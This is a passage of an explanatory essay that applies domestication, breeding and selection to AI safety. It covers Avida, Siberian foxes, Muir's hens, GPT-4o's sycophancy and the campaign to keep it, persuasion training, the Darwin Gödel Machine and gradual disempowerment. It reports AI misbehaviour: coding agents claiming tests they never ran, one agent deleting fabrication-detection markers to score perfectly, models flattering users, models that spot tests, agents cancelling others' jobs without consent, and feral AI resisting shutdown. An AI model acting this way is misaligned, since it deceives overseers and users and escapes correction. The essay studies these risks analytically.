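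Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, however. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Breeding also leaves old instincts in place, and after thousands of years of domestication dogs still bite and pigs still struggle at slaughter. Boudry thinks AI should never resist being switched off, and he sees no reason to give it a survival instinct that breeders would then have to remove. But models learn from human writing, so they may start with more of their makers' instincts than he thinks.

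A clever animal might also work out what the breeder wants and pretend. Boudry and Friederich answer that a model would pretend only if it already had selfish aims, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. They add that a Darwinian version of the objection would need each generation to become slightly more selfish without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Their first answer fails for simpler kinds of evasion, since Ofria's programs in Avida had no aims at all and still evolved to pass his test and then copy themselves faster. The second answer is stronger, because those programs evolved over many generations and the major AI models have had few.

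Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time, selection would probably favour those that resist being switched off. Domingos imagined an extreme case, a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to build their offspring. In 2026, Boudry replied in Quillette to biologists who take such scenarios more seriously than he does. He noted how hard it is to remove evolving nuisances, since smallpox is the only infectious human disease that people have eradicated.

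People have sometimes reversed ferality, at least on a small scale. In about 1949, five cats arrived on Marion Island, a South African possession near Antarctica. By 1977 they had more than 3,000 descendants, which were killing huge numbers of seabirds. South Africa used a virus, guns, traps and poison, and removed the last cats in 1991. Unlike software on the internet, though, the cats could not move elsewhere.

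Boudry and Friederich think that very intelligent AIs would probably plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. They think human intelligence has already shrunk the domain of natural selection, and they expect greater intelligence to shrink it further. A single dominant AI might well plan its development in this way. If there were many AIs, each could plan its own successors, but none would control the whole population, and the ones whose plans happened to produce the most copies would still become more common. To stop that, they would need something like Huxley's gardener to control the population as a whole.

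### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

Hendrycks expects competition to push companies towards riskier systems. Boudry and Friederich respond with the examples of aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer. Airlines compete for passengers, who want to travel safely, so neglecting safety is expensive. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, lawsuits over the airline's security failures contributed to its bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power once predicted that competing suppliers would lower their standards, but nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than most other sources, even counting accidents.

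Both cases show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, but regulators deserve much of the credit. Boudry himself attributes the nuclear safety record partly to the public's fear of radiation, which led to very strict rules. In aviation, competition sometimes does increase the danger. Boeing hurried its 737 MAX to market because Airbus had a more efficient rival, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide and Boeing had to correct it, but a similar correction may not be possible once an AI has started copying itself.

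Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences. The first is that engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant, whereas general-purpose AI could fail in ways nobody has listed. They reply that wide use also brings wide testing, so people will select AI systems by many different standards. The second is that developers do not understand how their models work inside. They reply that breeders did not know how genes worked either, and that this ignorance did not make their selection blind.

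This is true, but breeders who didn't fully understand what they were changing got some unpleasant surprises. Boudry and Friederich mention potatoes that turned poisonous. One was the Lenape, which American breeders released in 1967 because it made excellent crisps and withdrew in 1970 because it turned out to contain high levels of a natural toxin.

### The Siberian foxes

The best-known attempt to breed for docility began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, Siberia. According to Dugatkin (2018), the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev wanted to learn whether selecting foxes for tameness alone would also produce other traits common in domestic animals, such as floppy ears. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. His team reached into each cage and bred the foxes that reacted with the least fear. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated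 silver foxes* reports that only about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females in each generation became parents.

Within ten generations, some foxes sought human company, and according to popular accounts they had also developed floppy ears, curly tails and white patches. The institute also bred an aggressive line from the same kind of stock, so the direction of change depended on the breeders.

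In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019), Lord, Larson and colleagues showed that the Siberian experiment started with farmed foxes, not wild ones. They descended from stock on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes for fur since the 1880s. A 1922 photograph shows one farmer, Leo Frank, holding a fox, and in 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to found a Russian fur industry. Most of the supposed side effects of tameness had already appeared in Canada. Some were also rare in Siberia. Only 0.23 per cent of the selected foxes had ears that were slow to stand up, against 0.17 per cent of the others. White patches were more common, at about 12 per cent against 1 per cent. Lord and colleagues add that chance alone can cause large differences between small populations.

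Later work supports the critics on the foxes' origins but weakens the point about chance. A genetic study reported by the University of Illinois found that the Novosibirsk foxes are similar in ancestry to other farmed foxes but are among the most genetically diverse captive populations. On the side effects, *Defining the domestication syndrome* replied that the critics' criteria were too strict and that domestic animals share a small core of traits. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the data were still insufficient.

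This dispute is about ears and tails, and both sides accept that the foxes became tamer. The Canadian history changes the explanation for how quickly this happened. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* also concludes that Belyaev was selecting among differences already present in his first foxes. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up. A breeder therefore needs suitable variation to begin with, which AI developers can create through training. A breeder also needs a test that reveals the trait. A frightened fox shows its fear when a hand enters the cage, but a model may detect a test and behave well only during it.

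Lord and colleagues call a population domesticated if it lives alongside people or relies on surroundings that people have altered, whether or not people control its breeding. An AI that copied itself without permission but needed human data centres to run would still be domesticated in this sense, much as city rats might be. Biologists have not settled the definition, and in 2025 Spengler and Oliveira defended theirs against critics in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*. Whichever definition wins, the argument about AI depends mainly on who decides which copies to make.

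### Muir's hens

Hens in a shared cage peck one another, sometimes to death. Suppose a gene leads a hen to bully her cagemates. It changes her own output by *d* eggs a year and the output of each cagemate by *s* eggs. In a cage of *n* hens, it changes the total by

*d* + (*n* − 1) × *s*

If the bully gains 10 eggs by taking more of the food, and each of eight cagemates loses 3, the cage as a whole loses 14. A breeder who picks the best layer from each cage will favour the gene, and one who picks the best cages will reject it.

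William Muir, an animal geneticist at Purdue University in Indiana, bred hens by selecting whole cages. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes the experiment, which began in 1982. He housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that each cage held nine hens. Annual deaths fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) adds that output rose from 91 to 237 eggs for each hen placed in a cage. Much of the increase probably came from hens living longer, since the figure includes hens that died.

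Muir kept his unselected hens in single cages, so better conditions from one year to the next could explain part of the fall in deaths. A later experiment avoided this problem by putting three related lines in the same 12-bird cages, without trimming their beaks.

| Line | How breeders chose its ancestors | Deaths by 58 weeks of age |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | By productivity in single cages, for about 20 more years | 89% |
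| Control | At random | 54% |
| Muir's | By the performance of whole cages | 20% |

Of the three lines, the commercial hens laid the most eggs in single cages, but Muir's hens laid the most in shared cages. A hen on her own has no other hen to peck, so the commercial breeders cannot have rewarded pecking directly. Pecking probably came along with other traits that make a hen productive, and the breeders' tests could not reveal it. Farms also hid the problem by trimming beaks and dimming the lights to limit pecking.

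Selecting individuals can even fail to produce the trait breeders want. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment on quail with limited access to food. Over 23 rounds of selection for each bird's own growth, the birds got no heavier and more died. When researchers also considered each bird's effect on its cagemates, weight rose by about half a gram a round, or 12 grams in all.

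The hens are evidence both for and against Boudry and Friederich's argument. Breeders controlled the hens' reproduction completely and still produced a line in which nine out of ten died, so control does not guarantee that breeders will get only the traits they want. But Muir largely corrected the fault within a few generations once he measured how the hens performed in groups. A developer who tests each model alone could make the same mistake as the commercial breeders, and could avoid it by testing models with the people and other models they will work with.

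### How long control would have to last

Even good breeders would have to keep control for as long as the machines exist. Some writers on AI safety think this is impossible for a fully autonomous AI, one that runs its own mines, chip factories and power stations without people. Its parts wear out, so it must keep making new ones, and the parts and the software on them vary. Variants that are maintained and copied more often become more common, whether or not anyone intended it. A controller can remove only the harmful variants it detects. The controller may also develop faults, and so may whatever corrects them. Machines can tolerate heat and chemicals that would kill people, so these writers expect the process to make the Earth uninhabitable for humans within a few hundred years.

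The argument shows that some selection would occur, but not that it would be strong enough to matter, and its proponents have not calculated the rate. Suppose a variant leaves 3 per cent more copies than the rest in each generation, and inspectors remove a fraction *c* of its copies. It spreads only if

1.03 × (1 − *c*) > 1

so removing 3 per cent of the copies is enough to stop it. Inspectors do not have to be perfect, but they do have to recognise the variant at least occasionally.

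Unwanted changes are easier to detect in software than in chickens. A computer can reduce any file to a 256-bit fingerprint, and a random error has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of leaving that fingerprint unchanged. Comparing fingerprints shows whether a file has changed, but not how it will behave, since identical software can behave differently in new circumstances. It also doesn't show whether changes are good or bad in a system that keeps rewriting itself as it learns.

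Living bodies face a similar problem, because their cells vary and multiply. They suppress selection among cells well enough for most people to reach old age, though cancer causes about one death in six. Animal lineages last far longer than any one body, partly because each new animal starts from a single fertilised egg and does not inherit its parents' tumours. Operators could do something similar by regularly restoring an AI system from a master copy they had checked, though the system would lose whatever it had learned since the copy was made.

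Losing control is not certain, even over unlimited time, if the yearly risk falls fast enough. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent a year, the chance of keeping control would be 37 per cent over a century and less than 1 per cent over 500 years. If it started at 1 per cent a year but halved every decade, the chance of keeping control forever would be about 82 per cent. The risk would have to keep falling even as the machines became more capable, and the people in charge would have to keep funding the checks long after the last remembered accident.

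## 2025 and 2026: what developers, users and markets select for

Control over which AI systems get copied protects people only if those in control pick honest systems that are easy to correct. Boudry and Friederich expect them to, because customers want helpful products and companies want to avoid scandals. Hendrycks predicted that competition would also favour systems that merely appear useful. By 2025, experiments and the history of a product with hundreds of millions of users provided evidence on both predictions.

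### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The title refers to an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander used the god Moloch as a symbol of competition that leaves everyone worse off. For each of 1,024 products, one of these models wrote competing sales pitches, and GPT-4o-mini judged them while playing 20 different people. El and Zou then trained that model to reproduce the pitch that most of the 20 preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each judge thought of the pitches. They did the same with campaign statements and posts about news stories. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

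The table shows the results for text feedback on new products, candidates and stories. A win rate of 50 per cent means a tie with the untrained model. GPT-4o checked the messages for misleading claims.

| Setting | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
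| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model praised its soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing that killed at least 78 people, it put the death toll at 80. Populist language in the campaign statements rose from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama.

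The paper's abstract makes these increases look larger than they are. It reports 188.6 per cent more disinformation for Qwen on social media, which is about three extra posts in every hundred. It also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales from one training method with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing from the other. Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more readers, so a model can gain readers without adding falsehoods. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent while its win rate hardly changed. Those falsehoods cannot have won many customers, and retraining may just have made the model more error-prone. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the effect comes from retraining alone.

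A simulated audience that judges only the message can show which way training pushes a model. El and Zou also asked real people to choose between product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama, and the participants preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent. So real people shared the simulated customers' preference, at least in sales. But nobody in either audience received the product, whereas real customers can return it, leave a bad review or sue.

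Suppose a misleading seller wins 56 of the first 100 sales, an honest rival wins the other 44, and customers who feel cheated buy from the rival next time. The honest seller will have more total sales after two rounds if more than 12 of the 56 felt cheated. Voters and readers seldom get such a clear test of what they were told, so the results are more worrying for politics and news than for watch cases.

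### GPT-4o, the model that flattered its users

OpenAI had run into a similar problem with real users six months earlier. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several signals, such as correctness and safety, and making high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update of 25 April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

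Giving user ratings more weight can be enough to favor flattery, even if nobody at the company asked for it. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.6 higher on user ratings. If ratings carry a fifth of the weight, the flattering answer loses by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If they carry two-fifths, it wins by 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.06.

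Users influenced the choice again through an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions to different groups and compares the results. The users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, gives an account less favorable to OpenAI, in which the update won the test because people came back to it more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic.

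The updated model encouraged people's doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed its instructions on Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Boudry and Friederich would predict this quick correction. But OpenAI, the breeder in this case, had first chosen the flattering version over the objections of its own specialists, and it noticed the mistake because it was obvious to many people at once.

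### The campaign to keep it

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less. VentureBeat reports that the company cut sycophantic replies from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent. Many users were upset, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that month. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users.

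OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Protesters replied that ChatGPT switched people to newer models automatically and that free users could not choose GPT-4o. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal’, sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* reports that some threatened to cancel their subscriptions.

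The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) followed the campaign into the autumn in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Two weeks after the retirement, more than thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. By October a petition had 23,930 signatures. The campaigners had first demanded that OpenAI restore the model, then that it publish the weights, and finally only that it promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded. Lawsuits had alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' software to its models, but OpenAI will shut down the last text versions there on 14 January 2027.

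Users' attachment acted a little like selection. The August protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, where it held conversations that would otherwise have gone to GPT-5. If the unit of selection is the running copy, this increased GPT-4o's fitness. The protest also affected later models, since OpenAI writes that the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and new controls for warmth. Developers made these changes on purpose, so this effect belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

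However, users' attachment to GPT-4o did not change the final outcome. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which had no comparable movement behind them, and will remove its last text versions from the API on the same day as GPT-4.1. This single case of a six-month delay does not show that selection favours lovable models. That would take many cases in which such models lasted longer or left more descendants than others.

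The protesters had little power over whether the model was copied because OpenAI kept the weights. If OpenAI published them, anyone attached to the model could keep a copy and adapt it, so attachment would directly affect reproduction. Some users have already tried to build imitations (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers the attachment itself a safety concern, since a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, even if the model doesn't want this.

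Boudry accepts that some platforms will select AI for its power to hold people's attention, but he classes this as breeding by people with bad motives and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. The classification is correct, but the comparison is not reassuring, because smoking killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century even though cigarettes were always under human control.

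### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine automates much of a breeder's work. Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and named it partly after an earlier proposal, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang's system tests the change instead. It breeds coding agents, each consisting of a fixed language model and the software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. Only the software evolves. Each round has four steps:

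1. The system picks a parent from an archive, which starts with a single agent.
2. A language model examines the parent's record on coding problems and suggests an improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The system tests the child on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

An agent with a higher test score is more likely to become a parent, but one that already has many children is less likely to. If *a* is an agent's score, as a share of the problems solved, and *n* the number of its working children, its chance of being picked is proportional to

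1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half the problems and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves 30 per cent and has no children gets about 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be chosen next. This keeps the system from concentrating only on the early leaders.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software bugs, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On a second test, with exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had acquired better editing tools and had begun generating several solutions and choosing among them. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, much as harmful mutations preceded the hardest skill in Avida. When Zhang and colleagues removed either the archive or self-modification, the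 agents improved less.

Despite its name, the system is an example of breeding. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests, that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring, and that no agent reproduces outside the experiment. Unlike wild animals, the agents choose what to change in their own code, but they do not choose the standard for keeping those changes.

The standard can still fail. Some agents claimed to have run tests they had not run, and Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce such fabrications. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the checking program used to detect them. The test missed the fault that mattered, as the commercial breeders' single cages had, and Lo and Zhao's theorem about misdirected search implies that trying more variants would only have led to such a result sooner. A person noticed the problem by reading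 the code, which becomes harder as the number of generations grows.

### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

Users usually choose an assistant for what it does for them, much as those breeders chose hens for their output in single cages. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when several people's agents have to share something. They compared teams in which each person had an agent with a single agent that served everyone, using up to five recent models and 77 scenarios. Agents in a team could message one another. The table gives results for two Claude models. The budget and queue results are percentages of the best possible outcome, and the clinic results are the percentage of cases that ended well.

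| What people shared | Opus 5, an agent each | Opus 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, an agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| A queue for releasing software | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| A clinic's calendar | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one member had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

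Few of these failures look like selfishness. When the computing budget served sixteen people instead of four, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but it had the message in view only about half to two-thirds of the time when it paid. GPT and Qwen agents did stop or shrink other people's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per trial, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never. A Claude model judged what counted as consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's. Trials with such interference usually had better results for the group, so the agents that interfered most did not always do the most harm.

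Simple changes removed much of the gap. In the clinic, Opus 5's team rose from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84, after firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish each booking before the call ended. In the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran trials that had failed. When the software blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of Opus 5's reruns met the request, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without the block.

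The agents in this experiment did not reproduce, so it is not evidence about selection. But it does show why many customers can be satisfied with their agents while the group does badly. Someone whose agent secures a share of the budget has no reason to replace it, even if the group wastes most of the money. A clinic or a company can impose rules on every agent that uses its systems, but when strangers' agents meet on the open internet, there may be nobody to impose rules on them.

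### Evidence that competition rewards alignment

Competition has also made models better behaved. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used people's ratings of a language model's answers to train it to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. This kind of alignment made the product more attractive, and the rest of the industry soon adopted similar methods. Will Rinehart, whom Boudry quotes, argues that AI companies are racing towards better alignment. He says that newer models score better on alignment tests, and that the pressure to release them has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools.

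This is good evidence about faults that customers notice and dislike. An assistant that ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files loses business. The evidence is weaker for faults that customers enjoy, such as flattery, and for harm to people who are not customers, such as readers of a false news post. Rising test scores are also only partly reassuring, because some models can detect when they are being tested. The same kind of human rating that made Ouyang's model useful helped make GPT-4o flatter its users, so a market's effect on a fault depends on whether the people choosing can see it and whether it harms them.

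### Displacement without a selfish machine

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. In their account, competition acts on institutions rather than on AI models. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people can vote or buy elsewhere, and partly because institutions have always needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A firm gains on its rivals by replacing its workers with cheaper AI, and a state may also gain by replacing its officials and soldiers. As institutions need people less, people have less power to object by striking, refusing to fight or withholding taxes.

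Kulveit and colleagues add that the usual remedies may weaken together. Voters might ask the government to restrain companies, but companies that run the economy can pay for lobbying and shape what voters read. A government that depends on taxes from AI firms also has reason to side with them. In rich countries, personal income tax and social security contributions now supply about half of government revenue, so replacing workers with AI would make governments depend less on taxes from workers and more on taxes from AI firms.

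Oil states offer a partial test of whether people keep their rights when they are no longer economically useful. Many governments that live on oil revenue have little need of their citizens' taxes and pay little attention to their wishes. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Pensioners in many countries also keep a good income without working or fighting, because they vote. Formal rights can therefore outlast economic usefulness, at least where they are already strong and where other people still have the power to defend them. If nearly everyone became unnecessary at once, which no country has experienced, other people would no longer have that power.

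*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) starts instead from the machines' owners. Like Drexler, Estep thinks that instrumental convergence does not apply directly to today's language models, which have no final goals of their own. He writes that a model contains goals as a river contains water, since each user brings a different one. But the companies already do for their models nearly everything the theory predicted a machine would do for itself. They guard the weights against theft and copying, buy chips and energy, and keep making the models more capable. This resembles the claim in Butler's *Erewhon* that people do the machines' struggling for them.

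In the second half of the argument, the companies hand these tasks over to the models. Estep compares this to a car with two sets of controls, in which a computer learns from a human driver until the driver's pedals no longer do anything. His main example is Anthropic, where AI wrote a few per cent of the code before February 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share was over 90 per cent by September, according to the company's securities filing. Engineers now mostly direct and review the work, and they will find reviewing harder if the models become better at it than they are.

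The figures show that the work has moved, but not that the aims have changed. Guards can protect a bank's vault without coming to want the money, and a model can write security software without any tendency to protect itself. Estep expects models to acquire this tendency through training and daily practice. He presents no test of this, but researchers could train a model on such protective work and then test whether it resists replacement in unrelated tasks.

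Estep's remedy is also doubtful. He recommends that people merge with AI and suggests helping the major systems combine into one. This would end the competition between them, but it would also leave people with no alternative if the combined system served them badly. He advises against unnecessary barriers to the growth of AI's abilities, even though he says competing companies are training AI in the habits of protecting itself and acquiring more resources.

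## 2023 to 2026: whether AI could become a new evolving lineage

Estep's advice that people merge with AI has a counterpart in evolutionary biology. Some biologists argue that humans and AI could come to reproduce together, so that selection would act on the pair. Others think AI could evolve as a separate lineage and displace us. Both groups rely on the theory of major evolutionary transitions, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out in 1995.

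### How two microbes became one cell

In a major evolutionary transition, the unit of selection changes. Things that once reproduced alone can then reproduce only as parts of something larger. Genes joined into chromosomes this way, and single cells joined into bodies.

The best-known case is the complex cell, from which all animals, plants and fungi descend. Roughly two billion years ago, a bacterium came to live inside another kind of microbe, an archaeon. The ancestors of both had lived and reproduced alone. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria and lost most of their genes, many of which moved to the cell's nucleus. Human mitochondria have 37 genes, whereas free-living bacteria usually have thousands. Mitochondria can no longer live outside a cell, and very few complex cells can live without them.

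This partnership lasts because the partners reproduce together. A mitochondrion in an egg leaves lasting descendants only if the animal that grows from the egg has offspring, so selection favours mitochondria that keep the animal healthy. Most animals inherit mitochondria from their mother alone, which prevents two different kinds from competing inside one body. Mitochondria that harm their host can still spread, as the defective ones in *Neurospora* showed.

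According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, critics objected that the original list of eight transitions lacked unity. The eighth was human language, which changed how people pass on information but did not turn them into parts of a larger organism. Many biologists now apply the theory only to cases where a new kind of individual appears. By that standard, AI could change society as much as language did without causing a transition.

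### Red and green bacteria

Selection can act on pairs only if pairs reproduce, but reproduction is complicated and usually itself a product of selection. Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at a Max Planck Institute in Germany, argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that outside conditions can supply reproduction at first. He calls this ecological scaffolding. He imagines a pond in which a mat of bacteria grows around each reed. When one mat sinks, cells from another colonise the empty reed and grow into a similar mat. The mats vary, die and leave offspring, although the bacteria have no trait that evolved for living in groups.

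His colleagues tried a version of this with two strains of bacteria, one red and one green. They put an equal mixture of both into each of 60 wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and used each survivor to start two new ones, each with about 100 cells. When they picked the survivors at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds, but both colours persisted when they kept the communities closest to an even mixture.

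Selection between communities therefore overcame selection within them, as it did in Muir's hens. But the experimenters selected the communities throughout. In computer models, such communities can evolve interactions that preserve the mixture after outside selection stops. This experiment did not test whether its communities had done so.

### Children who inherit their parents' AI

For humans and AI, Rainey's scaffold would be a law. Everyone would have to carry an AI device, and every child would receive a device loaded with the contents of a parent's. Selection could then act on the pair under three conditions:

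- Pairs differ, because each AI has adapted to its owner.
- The AI affects how many children its owner has, for instance by influencing health or the choice of a partner.
- Children resemble their parents in both genes and AI.

Parents already hand down old phones with their apps and subscriptions. The law is still missing, and so is full mutual dependence, because people can still do without AI devices, although the devices cannot do without people. Rainey expects selection on the pairs of people and devices to make people more dependent, until the law is no longer necessary. He suggests that inheritance from a single parent would work best, as with mitochondria, and worries that a government or religious group could tamper with what children receive.

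He also considers the objection that people have long passed down hammers, which also affect survival. He answers that a hammer barely responds to its owner, while an AI learns from its owner and can prompt immediate action. This responsiveness is a reason to expect people and AI to adapt to each other faster, but it also makes the AI less likely to stay the same long enough for a child to inherit it.

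A human generation lasts about 28 years, and companies update their models several times a year. If just one update a year preserved 80 per cent of whatever distinguishes a parent's AI from everyone else's, about 0.2 per cent of the difference (0.8²⁸) would remain after a generation. Even if each update preserved 95 per cent, only about 24 per cent would remain. The company, which supplies much the same model to millions of other families, would influence a child's AI far more than the parents would.

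Selection on the pairs would also be slow. If pairs of one kind start as 1 per cent of the population and have 10 per cent more children than the rest, they would take about 48 generations, or some 1,350 years, to reach half. A government could pass the law soon, but its evolutionary effects would take centuries, although Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable".

### Three routes to a merger

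Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, developed the idea in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). They imagine a combined individual in which AI is the information centre and humans supply energy and reproduction. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), lists what they see as early signs: AI influences whom people meet and which careers they enter, people and AI systems shape each other's behaviour, and people increasingly rely on AI to remember and decide.

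These are signs of dependence, which is not enough for a transition. People have depended on wheat for about ten thousand years, and cultivated wheat depends on people, but each still reproduces separately.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three routes by which a human lineage might absorb something it made itself:

| Route | How it would work | What is missing today |
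|---|---|---|
| Lasting infrastructure | AI systems that do not reproduce influence which people have children | Human–AI pairs that leave offspring pairs |
| Partnership of lineages | AI systems reproduce and evolve independently, then become tied to humans | Independent AI lineages, and a stable tie to humans |
| Inherited AI | Children receive AI derived from their parents' | A reliable rule of inheritance |

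Rainey thinks current language models fit the infrastructure route. Companies retrain them and keep the improvements, but the models do not reproduce independently, a state he calls "persistence without descent". His standard is stricter than Lewontin's, by which a model that developers copy and adapt does leave descendants. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* loosens the standard further, using simulations to argue that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce. By that definition, AI systems that persist could undergo selection themselves, but this would not give human–AI pairs any offspring.

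Rainey's most plausible example involves companies instead of families. Companies vary and compete but seldom reproduce because, Yudkowsky argued, nobody can copy their senior managers. If an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and decision-making methods, someone could install a copy elsewhere, recruit staff and produce a company much like its parent in weeks. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines.

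The staff would then have less protection than mitochondria. A cell's lineage depends on healthy mitochondria because its descendants inherit them, but a company that can always recruit strangers does not depend on its employees having children or living well.

Even a true merger might leave humans in a subordinate position. In the complex cell, the archaeon's line gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium came to supply its energy. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondria, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried. He says in the institute's summary that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many past transitions reduced their members' autonomy but produced more stable forms of life. Stability is a poor measure of whether people would be better off, because few people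 would want to live like mitochondria, even though mitochondria are extremely fit in the evolutionary sense, having left an enormous number of copies.

The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that Rainey is setting out conditions, not making a prediction. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that he and Hochberg find it hard to foresee whether a merger would be adaptive. A combined individual need not have a single mind. Shi's *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026) asks what further organisation a single mind would require.

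Something that arises within a lineage can also break away from it. Rainey's example is a contagious tumour of dogs. Its cells descend from one dog that died thousands of years ago, and they have spread between dogs ever since, mainly during mating. A similar cancer, which Tasmanian devils pass on by biting, has killed most of the devils in many areas.

### Evolvable AI as a rival

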